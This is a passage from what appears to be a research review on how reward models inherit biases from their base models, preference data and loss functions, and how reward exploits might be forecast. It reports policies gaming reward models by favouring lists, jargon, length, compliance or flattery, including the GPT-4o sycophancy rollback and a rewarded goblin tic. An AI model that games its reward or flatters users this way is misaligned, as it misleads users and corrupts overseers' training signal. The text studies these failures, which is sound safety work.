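The biggest uncertainty is scale. Skywork's 2025 reward models were trained on 26 million pairs, about 250 times as many as the largest of these runs. If the Llama–Gemma trend continued, a difference in one-word answers would disappear well before that point. No one seems to have run the token search on those models, but Fein and colleagues tested several of them for other weaknesses, including two of the same size trained from different base models with the same pipeline. One test appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the correct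 answer to each question. It then measured whether the reward model favoured higher-confidence labels on the questions where it had scored the correct answer highest without a label. The ideal result is a correlation of 1.

| Reward model | Base model | Sides with a mistaken user | Confidence matches accuracy (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, 8B | Llama 3.1 | 31% | 0.35 |
| Skywork V2, 8B | Qwen3 | 24% | 0.18 |
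| Allen Institute for AI, 8B | Llama 3.1 | 58% | 0.27 |

Within the Skywork pipeline, switching the base model from Llama to Qwen roughly halved the match between confidence and accuracy, so some differences between base models remain after training on 26 million pairs. The tendency to side with a mistaken user depended more on the developer. It changed by seven points when the base model changed and by 27 when the developer did. These comparisons are only tentative evidence, because each row has one trained model and each model was tested only on the questions it could answer, so the percentages come from somewhat different questions. Still, they suggest that a forecaster should ask about the base model to predict how well confidence will match accuracy, and about the developer's recipe to predict how often the reward model will side with a mistaken user.

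### A lean towards the family's own text

The base model also influences how reward models rank longer responses. For *RewardBench 2*, a successor to the first leaderboard, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) collected responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. They had many reward models rank the eight responses to each prompt, and grouped the reward models by whether their base was Llama, Qwen or Tulu (a family of chat models from the Allen Institute for AI). Each group ranked text from its own base model, or that model's close relatives, higher than the other groups did. Better writing can't explain this pattern, because all the groups ranked the same responses.

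The researchers call the lean slight, though it is statistically significant. The base model's influence also showed up within each preference dataset when they separated the reward models by dataset. The preference data had an effect too, as reward models trained on Tulu's pairs, some of which contain responses by a Tulu model, favoured Tulu's text more than those trained on Skywork's pairs did.

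The Tulu models and Llama's chat models were trained from the same pretrained Llama model, yet reward models built on them favoured different text. Some of what a reward model inherits must therefore come from its base model's chat training, not from pretraining alone. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) recounts mixed evidence of such favouritism in prompted judges.

### Inherited gaps in skill

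A reward model may also inherit its base model's limitations. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models under controlled conditions and compared the best for each combination of base model and data. On mathematics, reward models based on Qwen's 7B chat model did best, making 71.6% of choices correctly when trained on Skywork's pairs or on Skywork's and Tulu's together. A reward model based on Llama's 70B chat model, ten times the size, scored 69.9%. Qwen's chat models are themselves strong at mathematics.

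Other skills also varied with the base model's training history. Three Tulu models come from successive stages of one chat-training process. Reward models based on the two later stages scored 86% on safety, compared with 90% for those based on the first. The Tulu chat models' own safety had also declined after the first stage. For both Llama and Qwen, reward models built from pretrained models with no chat training were worse on average.

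Such gaps are probably more useful for predicting exploits than a preference for "freedom". A reward model that can't follow a calculation can't mark down a confident wrong answer, so training a policy to score well tends to encourage such answers. A forecaster can also measure the gap in advance by giving the base model an ordinary mathematics test. But the forecaster still can't predict a particular exploit from weakness at mathematics, because the benchmark records how often the reward model picks the wrong answer but not which features misled it.

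### Difference, weakness or exploit?

A preference for "freedom" over "love" isn't clearly a weakness. To call it one, we would need a trusted reference that disagrees with the evaluator, and reasonable people could give either answer. The comparison does show that the two groups of reward models can't both match a single standard, but we can't tell from the scores which group is off, or whether both are.

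Arguably, any steady preference between two equally good answers is an error. Malik and colleagues built a test on this principle, with questions like "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, with smaller differences among the right answers than between right and wrong. Results varied widely with the base model. After training on Skywork's and Tulu's pairs together, the Qwen-based model scored 87.6, the Llama-based one 76.4, and one based on the first-stage Tulu model 60.6. But after training on Skywork's pairs alone, the Llama-based model scored higher than the Qwen-based one, 71.1 to 56.0. Knowing the base model without the data wouldn't have been enough to predict which reward model would favour some right answers over others.

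Human judgments are another possible reference. In 2025 Christian and colleagues compared their reward models with EloEverything, a website where 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. The reward models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.29 with the users' ranking and 0.55 with one another. The models therefore differ from these users in many of the same ways, whatever their base model. For example, the users ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it around 320th on average. The comparison is rough because the users were a self-selected group who saw pictures and answered a vaguer question.

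Some of the clearest errors in that study appeared in reward models built on different base models. One developer's Gemma-based and Llama-based models both gave very low scores to words for minority groups, even as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. The researchers suspect the cause is the preference data, where such words may appear mostly in rejected responses. Reward models also tended to score frequent English words higher, and for the "worst thing" question this held in eight of ten models even after the researchers controlled for how positive or negative each word was. This bias is more likely to have come from the base model, since language models assign common words high probability, but the study didn't test this directly.

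No one appears to have shown a policy exploiting an inherited value leaning. Christian and colleagues (2026) trained no policies. They infer an effect on behaviour from the top-scoring tokens, which optimization would favour most. Their evidence that the leaning extends beyond single words is the earlier search for longer replies. The two- and three-token part of that search used one Gemma-based model, so it can't show a difference between families. It is still unknown whether, for example, a Llama-based reward model would score career advice higher for urging independence.

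Most odd preferences of an evaluator are harmless if the policy never produces what they reward. An inherited preference is a more serious concern because it involves things the base model already tends to write, so a policy from the same family will sample them from the start. As an invented example, suppose such a policy answers "Love" 40% of the time and "Freedom" 10%, and the reward model scores "Love" half a point higher than "Freedom". With the drift penalty λ at 0.1, the odds of "Love" over "Freedom" go from 4 to 1 to about 600 to 1 under the optimal policy. A modest leaning shared by the policy and the evaluator could therefore wipe out variety. The drift penalty wouldn't help much, because it holds the policy close to a model with the same leaning.

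The closest thing to a test with real policies had mixed results. Malik and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a Tulu chat model against 17 reward models. The policy started with an average score of 54.1 on nine benchmarks. Training against nine sound Tulu-based reward models, whose own training data covered the same prompts, raised the average to about 60. Three reward models based on Llama's chat model scored higher on *RewardBench 2* than any of those nine, but the policies trained against them reached only 54.5 to 56.4. In best-of-16 selection, the same three Llama-based models outperformed every Tulu-based one.

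A mismatch in lineage was thus harmful under reinforcement learning but not under best-of-n. Reinforcement learning lets the policy move further from its starting point, so the policy may have found responses that the Llama-based models overrated. Alternatively, a reward model from the policy's own lineage may be better at separating that policy's good answers from its bad ones. Average benchmark scores can't distinguish these explanations because they don't show what the failing policies had learned to write.

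The matched pairs did best here, so a reward model's lean towards text from its own family does not necessarily make it worse at training a policy from that family. Reinforcement learning compares the policy's responses with one another, so a bonus that applies equally to all of them does not change which one wins. The bonus matters when the candidates come from different models, as when a developer uses a reward model to choose training data from several sources.

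Independent support for inherited values is thin so far. Christian and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Sonia Murthy and colleagues, who tracked how language models trade one value off against another during training on human preferences. The choice of base model also had a lasting effect in that study, with gaps that were largest at the start and narrowed without closing. But the study examined policies, not reward models, and no one seems to have repeated the one-word experiment with other base models at the scale of current preference datasets. Nor has anyone published a forecast in which they first measured a leaning in a new base model, then trained a reward model from it to see whether the leaning appeared. Such an experiment could be small, since the 2026 runs needed only models of two or three billion parameters and fewer than 110,000 pairs.

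## What the preference data teaches the reward model

Preference data exists before the reward model does, so anyone who has it can count in advance how often annotators chose the longer answer or the one with a list. These counts are informative only if the responses within pairs differ in the feature and annotators tend to favor one side when they do. For example, a dataset in which every response uses lists provides no evidence about whether people like lists. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) call a feature that varies within pairs a *measurable preference*, and one that also predicts annotators' choices an *expressed preference*.

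### From pairs of responses to a list of features

Counting works for features someone already suspects. Movva and colleagues wanted a method that would also find the others, and theirs has three steps.

It starts with an embedding model, which turns each response into a long row of numbers representing its content and style. The researchers subtract one response's numbers from the other's and train a *sparse autoencoder* on the differences. This small network must rebuild each difference from a few active features. It has 32 features for a whole dataset and uses about four of them for any one pair. (Researchers also train sparse autoencoders on a reward model's internal activations, but for that they need a finished reward model.)

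The features have no names, so a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes how the two responses in each pair differ, for example "uses emojis". Another language model applies that description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if these judgments correlate with the feature's activity.

The last step is a regression on the labels:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(α + β·z + γ·ℓ),

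where z is the feature's activity, positive when response A has more of it, and ℓ is the difference in word count. Because ℓ is in the equation, β measures the feature's pull between responses of equal length. Without ℓ, features that mostly stand for length rise up the list.

Movva and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model from Llama 3.2 3B on the same data to find out how much of the annotators' behaviour the features capture. They compared the features with the reward model by AUC, a measure of ranking accuracy on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Across seven datasets, the features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's gain over chance.

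The missing third is a concern for forecasting. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, partly because text embeddings probably don't encode whether an answer is right. The method would therefore be unlikely to reveal a preference for invented details, one of the clearest weaknesses found in the Skywork reward model. The regression also gives each feature a single weight for the whole dataset, so it can't represent a preference for lists in how-to guides and against them in letters of condolence.

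### What annotators favoured

The way developers generate responses limits what the labels can show. Annotators for two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's developers sampled responses from 21 language models, and those responses differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's developers asked one model for four responses with diverse values, and those responses differ mainly in what they recommend. A reward model could therefore learn a good deal about refusals from PRISM but very little from Community Alignment. A forecaster can identify these differences before anyone labels the responses.

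Preference labels often conflict across datasets. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and on LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers, but less likely in HH-RLHF, an early collection of conversations from Anthropic. Developers commonly mix such datasets, and the net effect is hard to predict from the individual datasets. The conflicting preferences might cancel out, or the reward model might learn which preference goes with which kind of prompt.

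The largest effect Movva and colleagues found on LMArena was voters' dislike of refusals. At equal length, a response's predicted chance of winning was 31 points lower if it refused and the other didn't. They found that the refused requests were often toxic and that voters had overwhelmingly chosen the less safe answer. They also compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method that uses a language model to propose the principles behind a set of choices. It found fewer statistically significant preferences and missed the votes against refusals.

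HH-RLHF annotators marked down responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question, by 14 points. A reward model could learn from this to penalize every expression of doubt. Movva and colleagues note that the pattern agrees with earlier research that found training on HH-RLHF made models more overconfident. They already knew of that result, so the agreement doesn't count as a successful prediction.

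The Community Alignment data provides something closer to a forecast. Responses that stressed sustainability and eco-friendly options did 34 points worse there, even though three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. This is probably because sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model might also penalize such responses when the environment does matter to the question. They didn't test this, though it could be done with a few hundred counterfactual pairs.

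### Changing the labels and training again

Researchers can use a regression to find a pattern in preference labels, but to show that a reward model will learn that pattern, they have to change the data and retrain the model.

Movva and colleagues took the LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was most active, swapped the chosen and rejected responses, and trained a reward model on the altered data. A reward model trained on the original labels got 8.9% of the safety questions in *RewardBench 2* right, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. The model trained with 1,000 labels swapped got 46.2% right, and accuracy on the rest of the benchmark didn't change measurably.

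This is good evidence that the method found labels that matter. It is weaker evidence of how much harm those labels had done, because swapping a label both removes its effect on training and adds the opposite effect. Some of the improvement may also come from the reward model learning something cruder than safety. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, searched *RewardBench 2* for surface patterns that give away the right answer, and found that apologetic refusals in the safety questions were almost always the chosen response. A reward model that favored apologies would therefore do well on those questions.

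In 2024, *From Lists to Emojis* measured how few pairs it takes to create a bias toward a format. It built a dataset of about 71,600 pairs, deleted every pair containing the format under study, and then added a small number of pairs in which the chosen response had the format and the rejected one was the same text without it. It trained reward models from an 8B Llama chat model and tested each on 200 pairs made the same way as the added ones.

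| Biased pairs added, as a share of the data | Picks the version with a list | Picks the version with bold type |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61% |
| 0.35% | 74% | 66% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% | not reported |

About 100 pairs were enough to move the reward model from no preference about lists to a clear preference for them. But these pairs were unusually potent because the responses in each differed only in format, and the researchers had deleted all the others, so no pair in the data favored the response without a list. In an ordinary dataset, thousands of pairs in which the list lost would have counteracted them. It is also unclear whether the effect depends on the share of biased pairs or on their number. In the 26 million pairs behind Skywork's 2025 reward models, a 0.14% share would be about 36,000 pairs.

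The experiment shows that the useful statistic is how often the list wins in pairs where only one response has a list. The list won every such pair, but lists were so rare in the whole dataset that a forecaster who measured only their overall frequency would have predicted no bias. In the top row, the reward model leaned slightly towards bold type after training on no examples of it, so that leaning probably came from the base model.

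### When a skew in the data predicts a preference

Real datasets have milder skews, and their features are mixed together. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* examined 2,500 pairs from an earlier Skywork collection that developers had used to train four public reward models. When only one response was formatted as a list, the list was labelled as preferred 65.5% of the time. For technical jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

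The researchers then used counterfactual pairs to compare how strongly each feature's presence correlated with being chosen by people and by the four reward models. The average correlation across length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. The paper suggests that standard training magnifies small skews in the data into larger misplaced preferences.

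These correlations don't show that the reward models exaggerate what was in their training labels. Both come from counterfactual pairs, so they show only that the models disagree with people about isolated features. Showing exaggeration would have required comparing the models' preferences with the training labels on the same kind of pair, because a list in the training data may come with a better-organized answer, while in a counterfactual pair the list is the only difference.

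Individually, the features fit the theory badly. Lists had the larger reported skew in the training data, and the reward models picked the list version in 89.5% of counterfactual pairs. But people picked it about as often, so models and people disagreed least about lists. Jargon had a much smaller skew, yet the models disagreed with people about it more than half the time. They chose the jargon-heavy version in 47.5% of counterfactual pairs, close to the 54.4% in the training labels, while people chose it in only 20.9%. The models hardly exaggerated the skew in the jargon labels, but they failed to learn people's dislike of jargon, which was absent from those labels.

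The label counts correctly predicted the direction of the list preference but would have been a poor guide to the reward model's weaknesses. A forecaster needs to know what people think of the feature in isolation, and can find out before training by showing annotators a hundred counterfactual pairs, which differ only in that feature.

Some of these weaknesses may not come from the Skywork pairs. Three commercial models used as judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also overrated long and vague answers, although nobody had fine-tuned them as reward models on those pairs. Two of the four reward models were built on Gemma and two on Llama, so comparing them by base model might have helped to separate the base model's influence from that of the preference data, but the study reports only the average of all four.

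The researchers also tried to correct the reward models with new data. For each feature, they added between 500 and 1,000 pairs in which the rejected response had that feature, then fine-tuned the models again. The models picked the jargon version 26 points less often and the vague version 30 points less often. The changes for lists and flattery were small enough to be due to chance. This shows that new data can remove a weakness, but it doesn't show what caused the weakness.

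Training a reward model to reduce some biases can also strengthen others. *From Lists to Emojis* tested a reward model before and after other researchers had fine-tuned it on data designed to reduce several biases, though not format bias. Its preference for bold type weakened, but it picked the list version 84% of the time, up from 68.5%. A forecaster who saw the word "debiased" in the model's documentation might have expected its preference for lists to weaken too.

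The same study compared label counts with the preferences of trained models. In the 700,000 pairs used to train one reward model, exclamation marks were very slightly rarer in chosen responses than in rejected ones (15.4% against 15.9%), and links were slightly more common. The model picked the version with exclamation marks only 28.5% of the time and the version with links 64.5% of the time. Both preferences match the direction of the gaps in the data, but such small gaps could hardly have predicted how strong the preferences would be. Zephyr, a chat model whose probabilities can serve as reward scores, picked the version with exclamation marks 72% of the time, even though they were also rarer in the chosen responses of its training data (22.5% against 24.0%).

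Ravuru and Srivastava ran the most careful test of whether a model uses a pattern in its data, though they tested small text classifiers rather than reward models. The classifiers learned to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The researchers had a language model propose surface patterns as short pieces of code, and kept ten that predicted the labels. They then edited each pattern out of the text while preserving the meaning, and measured whether the classifier's prediction changed. BERT relied on nine of the patterns, and RoBERTa, trained on the same data, relied on six. Neither relied on one of the ten, even though it multiplied the odds of one label by ten.

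If reward models behave similarly, each skew in the data is a candidate exploit, and which ones matter depends partly on the base model. Ravuru and Srivastava didn't test this. They applied only the pattern search to preference data and examined no reward model. Their preference data was also a benchmark, so the patterns they found show how a reward model could score well through shortcuts, not what it would learn in training.

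### What carries over to new responses

During policy training a reward model scores responses that were never in its preference data. What it has memorized about particular pairs matters less there than the rules it applies to new ones. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, found a way to tell these apart. They trained the same one-billion-parameter Llama model on 25 random subsets of a dataset, arranged so that each pair was in 20 subsets and missing from five. For each pair they calculated

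memorization = P(correct | pair in training) − P(correct | pair held out),

where "correct" means that the reward model ranks the two responses as the annotator did. A high value marks a pair that the model gets right only if it has seen it. The researchers did this for PRISM and Community Alignment, labelled every response with 84 features, and used a small neural network to find which features went with success on seen and unseen pairs.

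On unseen pairs, the reward models tended to favor longer, more complex responses and responses that complied with the request. They had to memorize the cases in which an annotator had preferred a short answer or a refusal. Verhoeven and colleagues describe this as overgeneralizing. Favoring long or compliant responses is right often enough to lower the training loss, and the models memorize the exceptions, but they apply only the general rule to new responses.

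In PRISM, the strongest influence on memorization was which of the 21 language models had written the responses. The reward models had learned each one's stylistic quirks and favoured the language models that people liked on average. In Community Alignment, where a single model wrote all the responses, the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from annotators with at most a secondary education. These annotators discussed the same topics as the others and wrote equally good English, but almost all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Something in their prompts and choices apparently identified the wave, and the reward models memorized it.

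A policy could gain more from some of these lessons than from others. It can't change who wrote the prompt, so it gains little from what the reward model has learned about recruitment waves. It can imitate the style of a well-liked model if its own samples sometimes resemble that style. Writing more and agreeing to everything are easier still. A forecaster reading a dataset should therefore give most weight to simple features that hold across many prompts, even if some stranger feature predicts the labels better.

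Verhoeven and colleagues stress that their results are associations, not causes. The estimates are noisy because each pair had only five held-out runs. The features explained between a third and two thirds of the variation. A smaller set of runs with a larger Llama model led to the same conclusions.

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, studied the same question in chat models trained directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. They had GPT-4o-mini name the three most prominent differences between the chosen and rejected responses in 200 pairs, then do the same for the trained and original models' answers to new prompts. The kinds of difference appeared in similar proportions in both comparisons, so a difference that was common in the training pairs was usually common in what the model learned.

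One of their comparisons suggests that the proportions in the training data do not always carry over to the trained model. They paired responses from a Gemma model with responses from a weaker Mistral model, then either had a reward model choose the winner or automatically labelled Gemma's response the winner. The share of useful differences, such as being more helpful or more truthful, was similar in the two sets of training pairs, at 40% with the reward model's labels and 36% with the automatic ones. In the answers of a Llama model trained on the pairs, the shares were 29% and 19% respectively. The automatic labels probably did more harm because they favoured every quirk of Gemma's style, including its emojis, in every pair. A forecaster would therefore want to know how consistently a feature wins as well as how often it appears.

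### From a skew to a habit

The 65.5% skew towards lists can serve to work out what a policy would do if the reward model learned it exactly. Suppose the reward model adds a fixed bonus w to any response with a list. Among pairs that differ in this way, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the labels, so

σ(w) = 0.655, which gives w = log(0.655 / 0.345) ≈ 0.64.

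Optimization multiplies the policy's odds of using a list by exp(w / λ). With the drift penalty λ at 0.25, that factor is about 13. If the starting policy uses lists in 10% of its responses, its odds rise from 1:9 to about 1.44:1, so the optimized policy uses lists in about 59% of its responses. The same calculation for jargon uses the 54.4% skew, which gives a bonus of 0.18.

| Feature, at 10% of responses before training | λ = 1 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.1 |
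|---|---|---|---|
| Lists (65.5% skew) | 17% | 59% | 99% |
| Jargon (54.4% skew) | 12% | 18% | 39% |

The reward model correctly predicts that people choose the list about two times in three, but the policy still ends up using lists nearly everywhere if the penalty is weak. The third of cases in which people preferred prose has no influence unless the reward model can tell those cases from the others. Tastes differ between people as well as between questions. In Community Alignment, the choice between lists and paragraphs was the most divisive, and Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs.

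The calculation assumes that the list itself produced the 65.5%. If lists tended to accompany better answers, a reward model that could recognize the better answers would give the list a smaller bonus. The calculation also assumes that the bonus is the same for every prompt, that the policy's responses with and without lists would otherwise score equally, and that training reaches the exact optimum, though real training usually stops earlier. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during training. This framework may eventually replace rough estimates like this one.

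A policy can also learn to use more lists and bold type without a skewed preference dataset. *From Lists to Emojis* used four of its reward models to label responses from a Llama chat model, then trained the chat model on the results. The chat model used more lists and bold type after every run, including the one with the baseline reward model, whose preference data contained neither format. It had often used both before this training, so the labelled responses included many examples of them.

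### Two failures traced to their feedback

Developers sometimes publish accounts of reward failures that show what a forecaster inside the company might have known. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour agreeable responses, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

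Changing the weights on the reward signals can change whether training encourages flattery, even if the signals themselves stay the same. Suppose the main signal takes 0.3 points off a flattering response and the thumbs signal adds 0.5. With weights of 0.8 on the main signal and 0.2 on the thumbs signal, flattery loses 0.14 points overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it gains 0.02, and training begins to encourage it. A forecaster who studied only the thumbs data could have named flattery as the likely exploit type, but would have needed the weights to predict whether training would encourage it.

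OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but their release checks included no test for it. The general evaluations looked good, users in a small trial liked the new model, and the company released it although some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It says that each change had looked beneficial on its own, and it reports no training run without the thumbs data, so how much that data contributed to the failure remains uncertain.

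OpenAI established more firmly why ChatGPT mentioned goblins so often. The "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of the mentions of goblins, so OpenAI compared how each reward signal scored outputs with and without creature words. The signal for that personality immediately stood out. This comparison tests a finished evaluator, so OpenAI could have run it before training if someone had thought to check for creature words.

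Users and staff noticed the habit after the launch of GPT-5.1, but by the time OpenAI found the cause, GPT-5.5 was already in training. Its fine-tuning data mentioned goblins and gremlins often, and a further search also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI warns that a rewarded tic can also spread when developers reuse a model's outputs as preference data. A forecaster should therefore ask which models wrote a dataset's responses and which evaluators trained those models.

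Outsiders can rarely trace a model's behaviour to its training data, because most companies keep that data private. But the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes the data and code it uses to turn a pretrained model into an assistant. In September 2026, Ai2 reported that Goodfire, an interpretability company, had used these materials to predict changes in a language model's behaviour and trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples.

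## What the loss function and the form of the score contribute

Two developers who start from the same base model and the same preference pairs can still produce reward models with different weaknesses. The loss function determines how much each pair changes the weights. It also leaves parts of the score undetermined, and those parts depend on the base model or on chance. A forecaster can work out much of this on paper before training.

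### What Bradley–Terry training leaves free

Because the Bradley–Terry loss uses only score differences, adding the same amount c(x) to every score for a prompt x has no effect on it:

[ r(x, y⁺) + c(x) ] − [ r(x, y⁻) + c(x) ] = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻),

so every predicted preference stays the same, and so does the loss. As Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out, the zero level of a reward model's scores is therefore arbitrary for each prompt. If a coding answer scores 4 and a condolence letter scores 2, the coding answer isn't necessarily better.

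This freedom matters when a developer compares scores across prompts. For example, a filter that keeps every training example scoring above 3 would favour prompts that happened to receive high constants. The freedom creates no exploit when a policy's responses are compared only with other responses to the same prompt, because c(x) cancels there too.

The loss also doesn't constrain features that never differ within a pair. Let h be the list of numbers representing the network's internal state at the end of a response, and w the weights of the added layer, so that the score is w·h. The loss depends on w only through w·(h⁺ − h⁻), where h⁺ and h⁻ are the states for the preferred and rejected responses. If a feature has the same value in both responses of every pair, its entry in h⁺ − h⁻ is always zero, and its weight stays at its initial value. If every pair is in English, for example, the loss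 doesn't determine how a French reply should score against an English one. Training usually changes the lower layers too, so the feature's effect on the score may drift, and no pair corrects it. This may be why the reward model trained without any bold type still scored it slightly higher.

Features that always vary together cause a subtler problem. In an invented example, the chosen response in every pair is both more accurate and longer, and the difference in length is three times as large as the difference in accuracy in the base model's internal state. With accuracy listed first, h⁺ − h⁻ is therefore (1, 3). The loss constrains only the total w₁ + 3w₂, so many combinations of weights would fit equally well. Training that starts from zero and adjusts only w always moves it in the direction (1, 3). Length ends up with three times the weight of accuracy and, because its difference is also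 three times as large, contributes nine times as much to the score difference. A policy could then get nine tenths of that score difference by writing longer responses that are no more accurate.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) defines *connectivity*, a measure of how well a dataset protects against such gaps. It compares the variation within training pairs with the variation among the responses that the reward model will later score. For a linear score, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, which is roughly the amount of variation in the direction that the pairs cover worst. Lower connectivity allows larger errors.

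They trained linear scores on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. Two datasets that emphasize safety had low connectivity to the test set, and the resulting models reached 74% and 75% accuracy. A third dataset, with the highest connectivity, reached 78%, and UltraFeedback's own training pairs reached 82%. A forecaster could calculate connectivity from the base model and the data alone. But it is a worst-case measure, so a low value indicates that the reward model may score something incorrectly, not which feature it will overrate.

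### Which pairs keep changing the weights

Write d for the chosen response's lead in score over the rejected one. At each training step, a pair changes the weights in proportion to

(1 − σ(d)) · ∇( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ),

where ∇ gives the direction in weight space that widens the lead fastest. The factor 1 − σ(d) is the probability that the model currently assigns to the rejected response. A pair that the model has wrong by three points, with a factor of 0.95, therefore counts 20 times as much as one that it has right by three. Mislabelled pairs keep pulling hard on the weights, and so do genuine exceptions to a general rule, which may be why reward models memorize such exceptions.

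The factor never reaches zero, so even correctly ranked pairs keep changing the scores slightly. When a feature wins some pairs and loses others, as lists did, the opposing changes eventually balance and its bonus settles. If a feature wins every pair, no pair lowers its bonus, which grows for as long as training continues. To predict the size of that bonus, a forecaster needs the learning rate and the number of training steps as well as the data.

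*When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) examines the other half of the formula. The size of this half is exactly the distance between the two internal states, ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖, for the added layer, and that distance sets an upper bound for the layers below. Two pairs that the model gets equally wrong can therefore produce updates of very different sizes. A refusal and a compliant answer produce a large update because their internal states are far apart, while a correct program and a copy with one fatal bug produce a small one because theirs are close together. On the RewardBench benchmark, reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and updates.

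This analysis suggests that any reward model trained with the plain loss should be weakest where a response looks right except for one decisive mistake. To test the explanation, Xie and colleagues divided each pair's contribution by its distance, relative to a running average. They trained reward models with and without this change, using two base models and two datasets. Accuracy on reasoning rose in all four combinations, by 3.3 to 7.6 points, while accuracy in other categories changed less and sometimes fell.

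The change had much less effect on both models' preference for style. On the hard cases of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more attractive style, accuracy rose only from 29% to 32%, while guessing would have given 50%. The loss may explain part of the models' trouble with subtle errors, but most of their preference for style evidently had another source.

### When preferences don't fit the formula

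The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that each response has a single score. Real preferences can be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, for instance when annotators with different tastes label different pairs. No set of scores can reproduce such a cycle. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training then finds the scores that best fit the preferences, as measured by the KL divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities, averaged over pairs in proportion to how often the dataset compares them.

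The frequency of each comparison can therefore decide which response gets the highest score. In an invented example, 70% of people choose A over B, 70% choose B over C, and 70% choose C over A. If the dataset contains equal numbers of each comparison, all three responses get the same score. If it contains ten times as many comparisons of A with B as of each other pair, A gets the highest score and B the lowest. The reward model then predicts that 59% of people would choose A over C, when 70% choose C. Best-of-n would return A whenever all three responses were available.

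More data doesn't remove this kind of error. In a synthetic experiment, even with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the preferences fitted the formula and 6.6 when they didn't.

Pukdee and colleagues also work out what the score means when chosen and rejected responses come from separate, independent sources. Let p₊(y | x) be the probability that the source of chosen responses produces y, and p₋(y | x) the same for rejected ones. Apart from the arbitrary constant, the ideal score is

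r(x, y) = log( p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x) ).

Such a reward model detects which source wrote a response. Developers create one when they take chosen responses from a strong model and rejected responses from a weak model. Suppose the strong model uses emojis in 30% of its responses and the weak one in 5%, and emoji use is unrelated to the responses' other features. The bonus for using emojis is then log[(0.30/0.70) / (0.05/0.95)], or about 2.1 points, even if no reader cares about emojis. A forecaster could calculate this bonus from samples of the two models' writing.

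To correct a known bias, developers often add pairs in which they edited one response to produce the other. These pairs violate the independence condition, and Pukdee and colleagues warn that the formula may suit them badly.

### What other losses change

Many datasets record how strongly an annotator preferred a response, which the plain loss ignores. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) argues that ignoring it can lead to overfitting, particularly on noisy data. One remedy puts a margin m inside the formula, giving −log σ(d − m), so that a strongly preferred response has to lead by more. With m = 3, training pushes the scores apart as strongly when the preferred response already leads by three points as the plain loss would for a tie. Another multiplies the pair's loss by m. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses weights of 1, 3 and 10, so a good response paired with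 a bad one counts ten times as much as two responses of equal quality. It adapts a scheme in which GPT-4o set the weights, so GPT-4o's biases become part of the reward model's training history.

Both remedies give more influence to large, obvious differences, so they probably leave the reward model weaker on subtle ones. Regression instead trains the model to predict a rating, such as helpfulness from 0 to 4, by minimizing the squared error. Its scores have a fixed zero, and a pair of responses stops affecting training once the predictions match the ratings, so the bonus for a feature that always marks the better response can't keep growing. The likely weakness of regression is that ratings are coarse, so two responses with the same rating may not be equally good.

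In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both preferences and ratings for the same responses, which made the comparison possible. They trained every model from the same 70B Llama chat model. Xie and colleagues compared several losses on 80,000 pairs from another collection. The table gives overall RewardBench accuracy in percent, and figures are comparable only within a column.

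| Loss | Gemma 2B | Llama 3B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 72.3 | 75.2 | 91.5 |
| Margin inside the formula | 71.2 | 74.2 | 91.5 |
| Margin as a weight | 72.5 | 74.8 | 92.7 |
| Labels treated as slightly uncertain | 70.0 | 74.4 | not tested |
| Updates divided by distance | 73.6 | 77.0 | not tested |
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | not tested | not tested | 93.0 |

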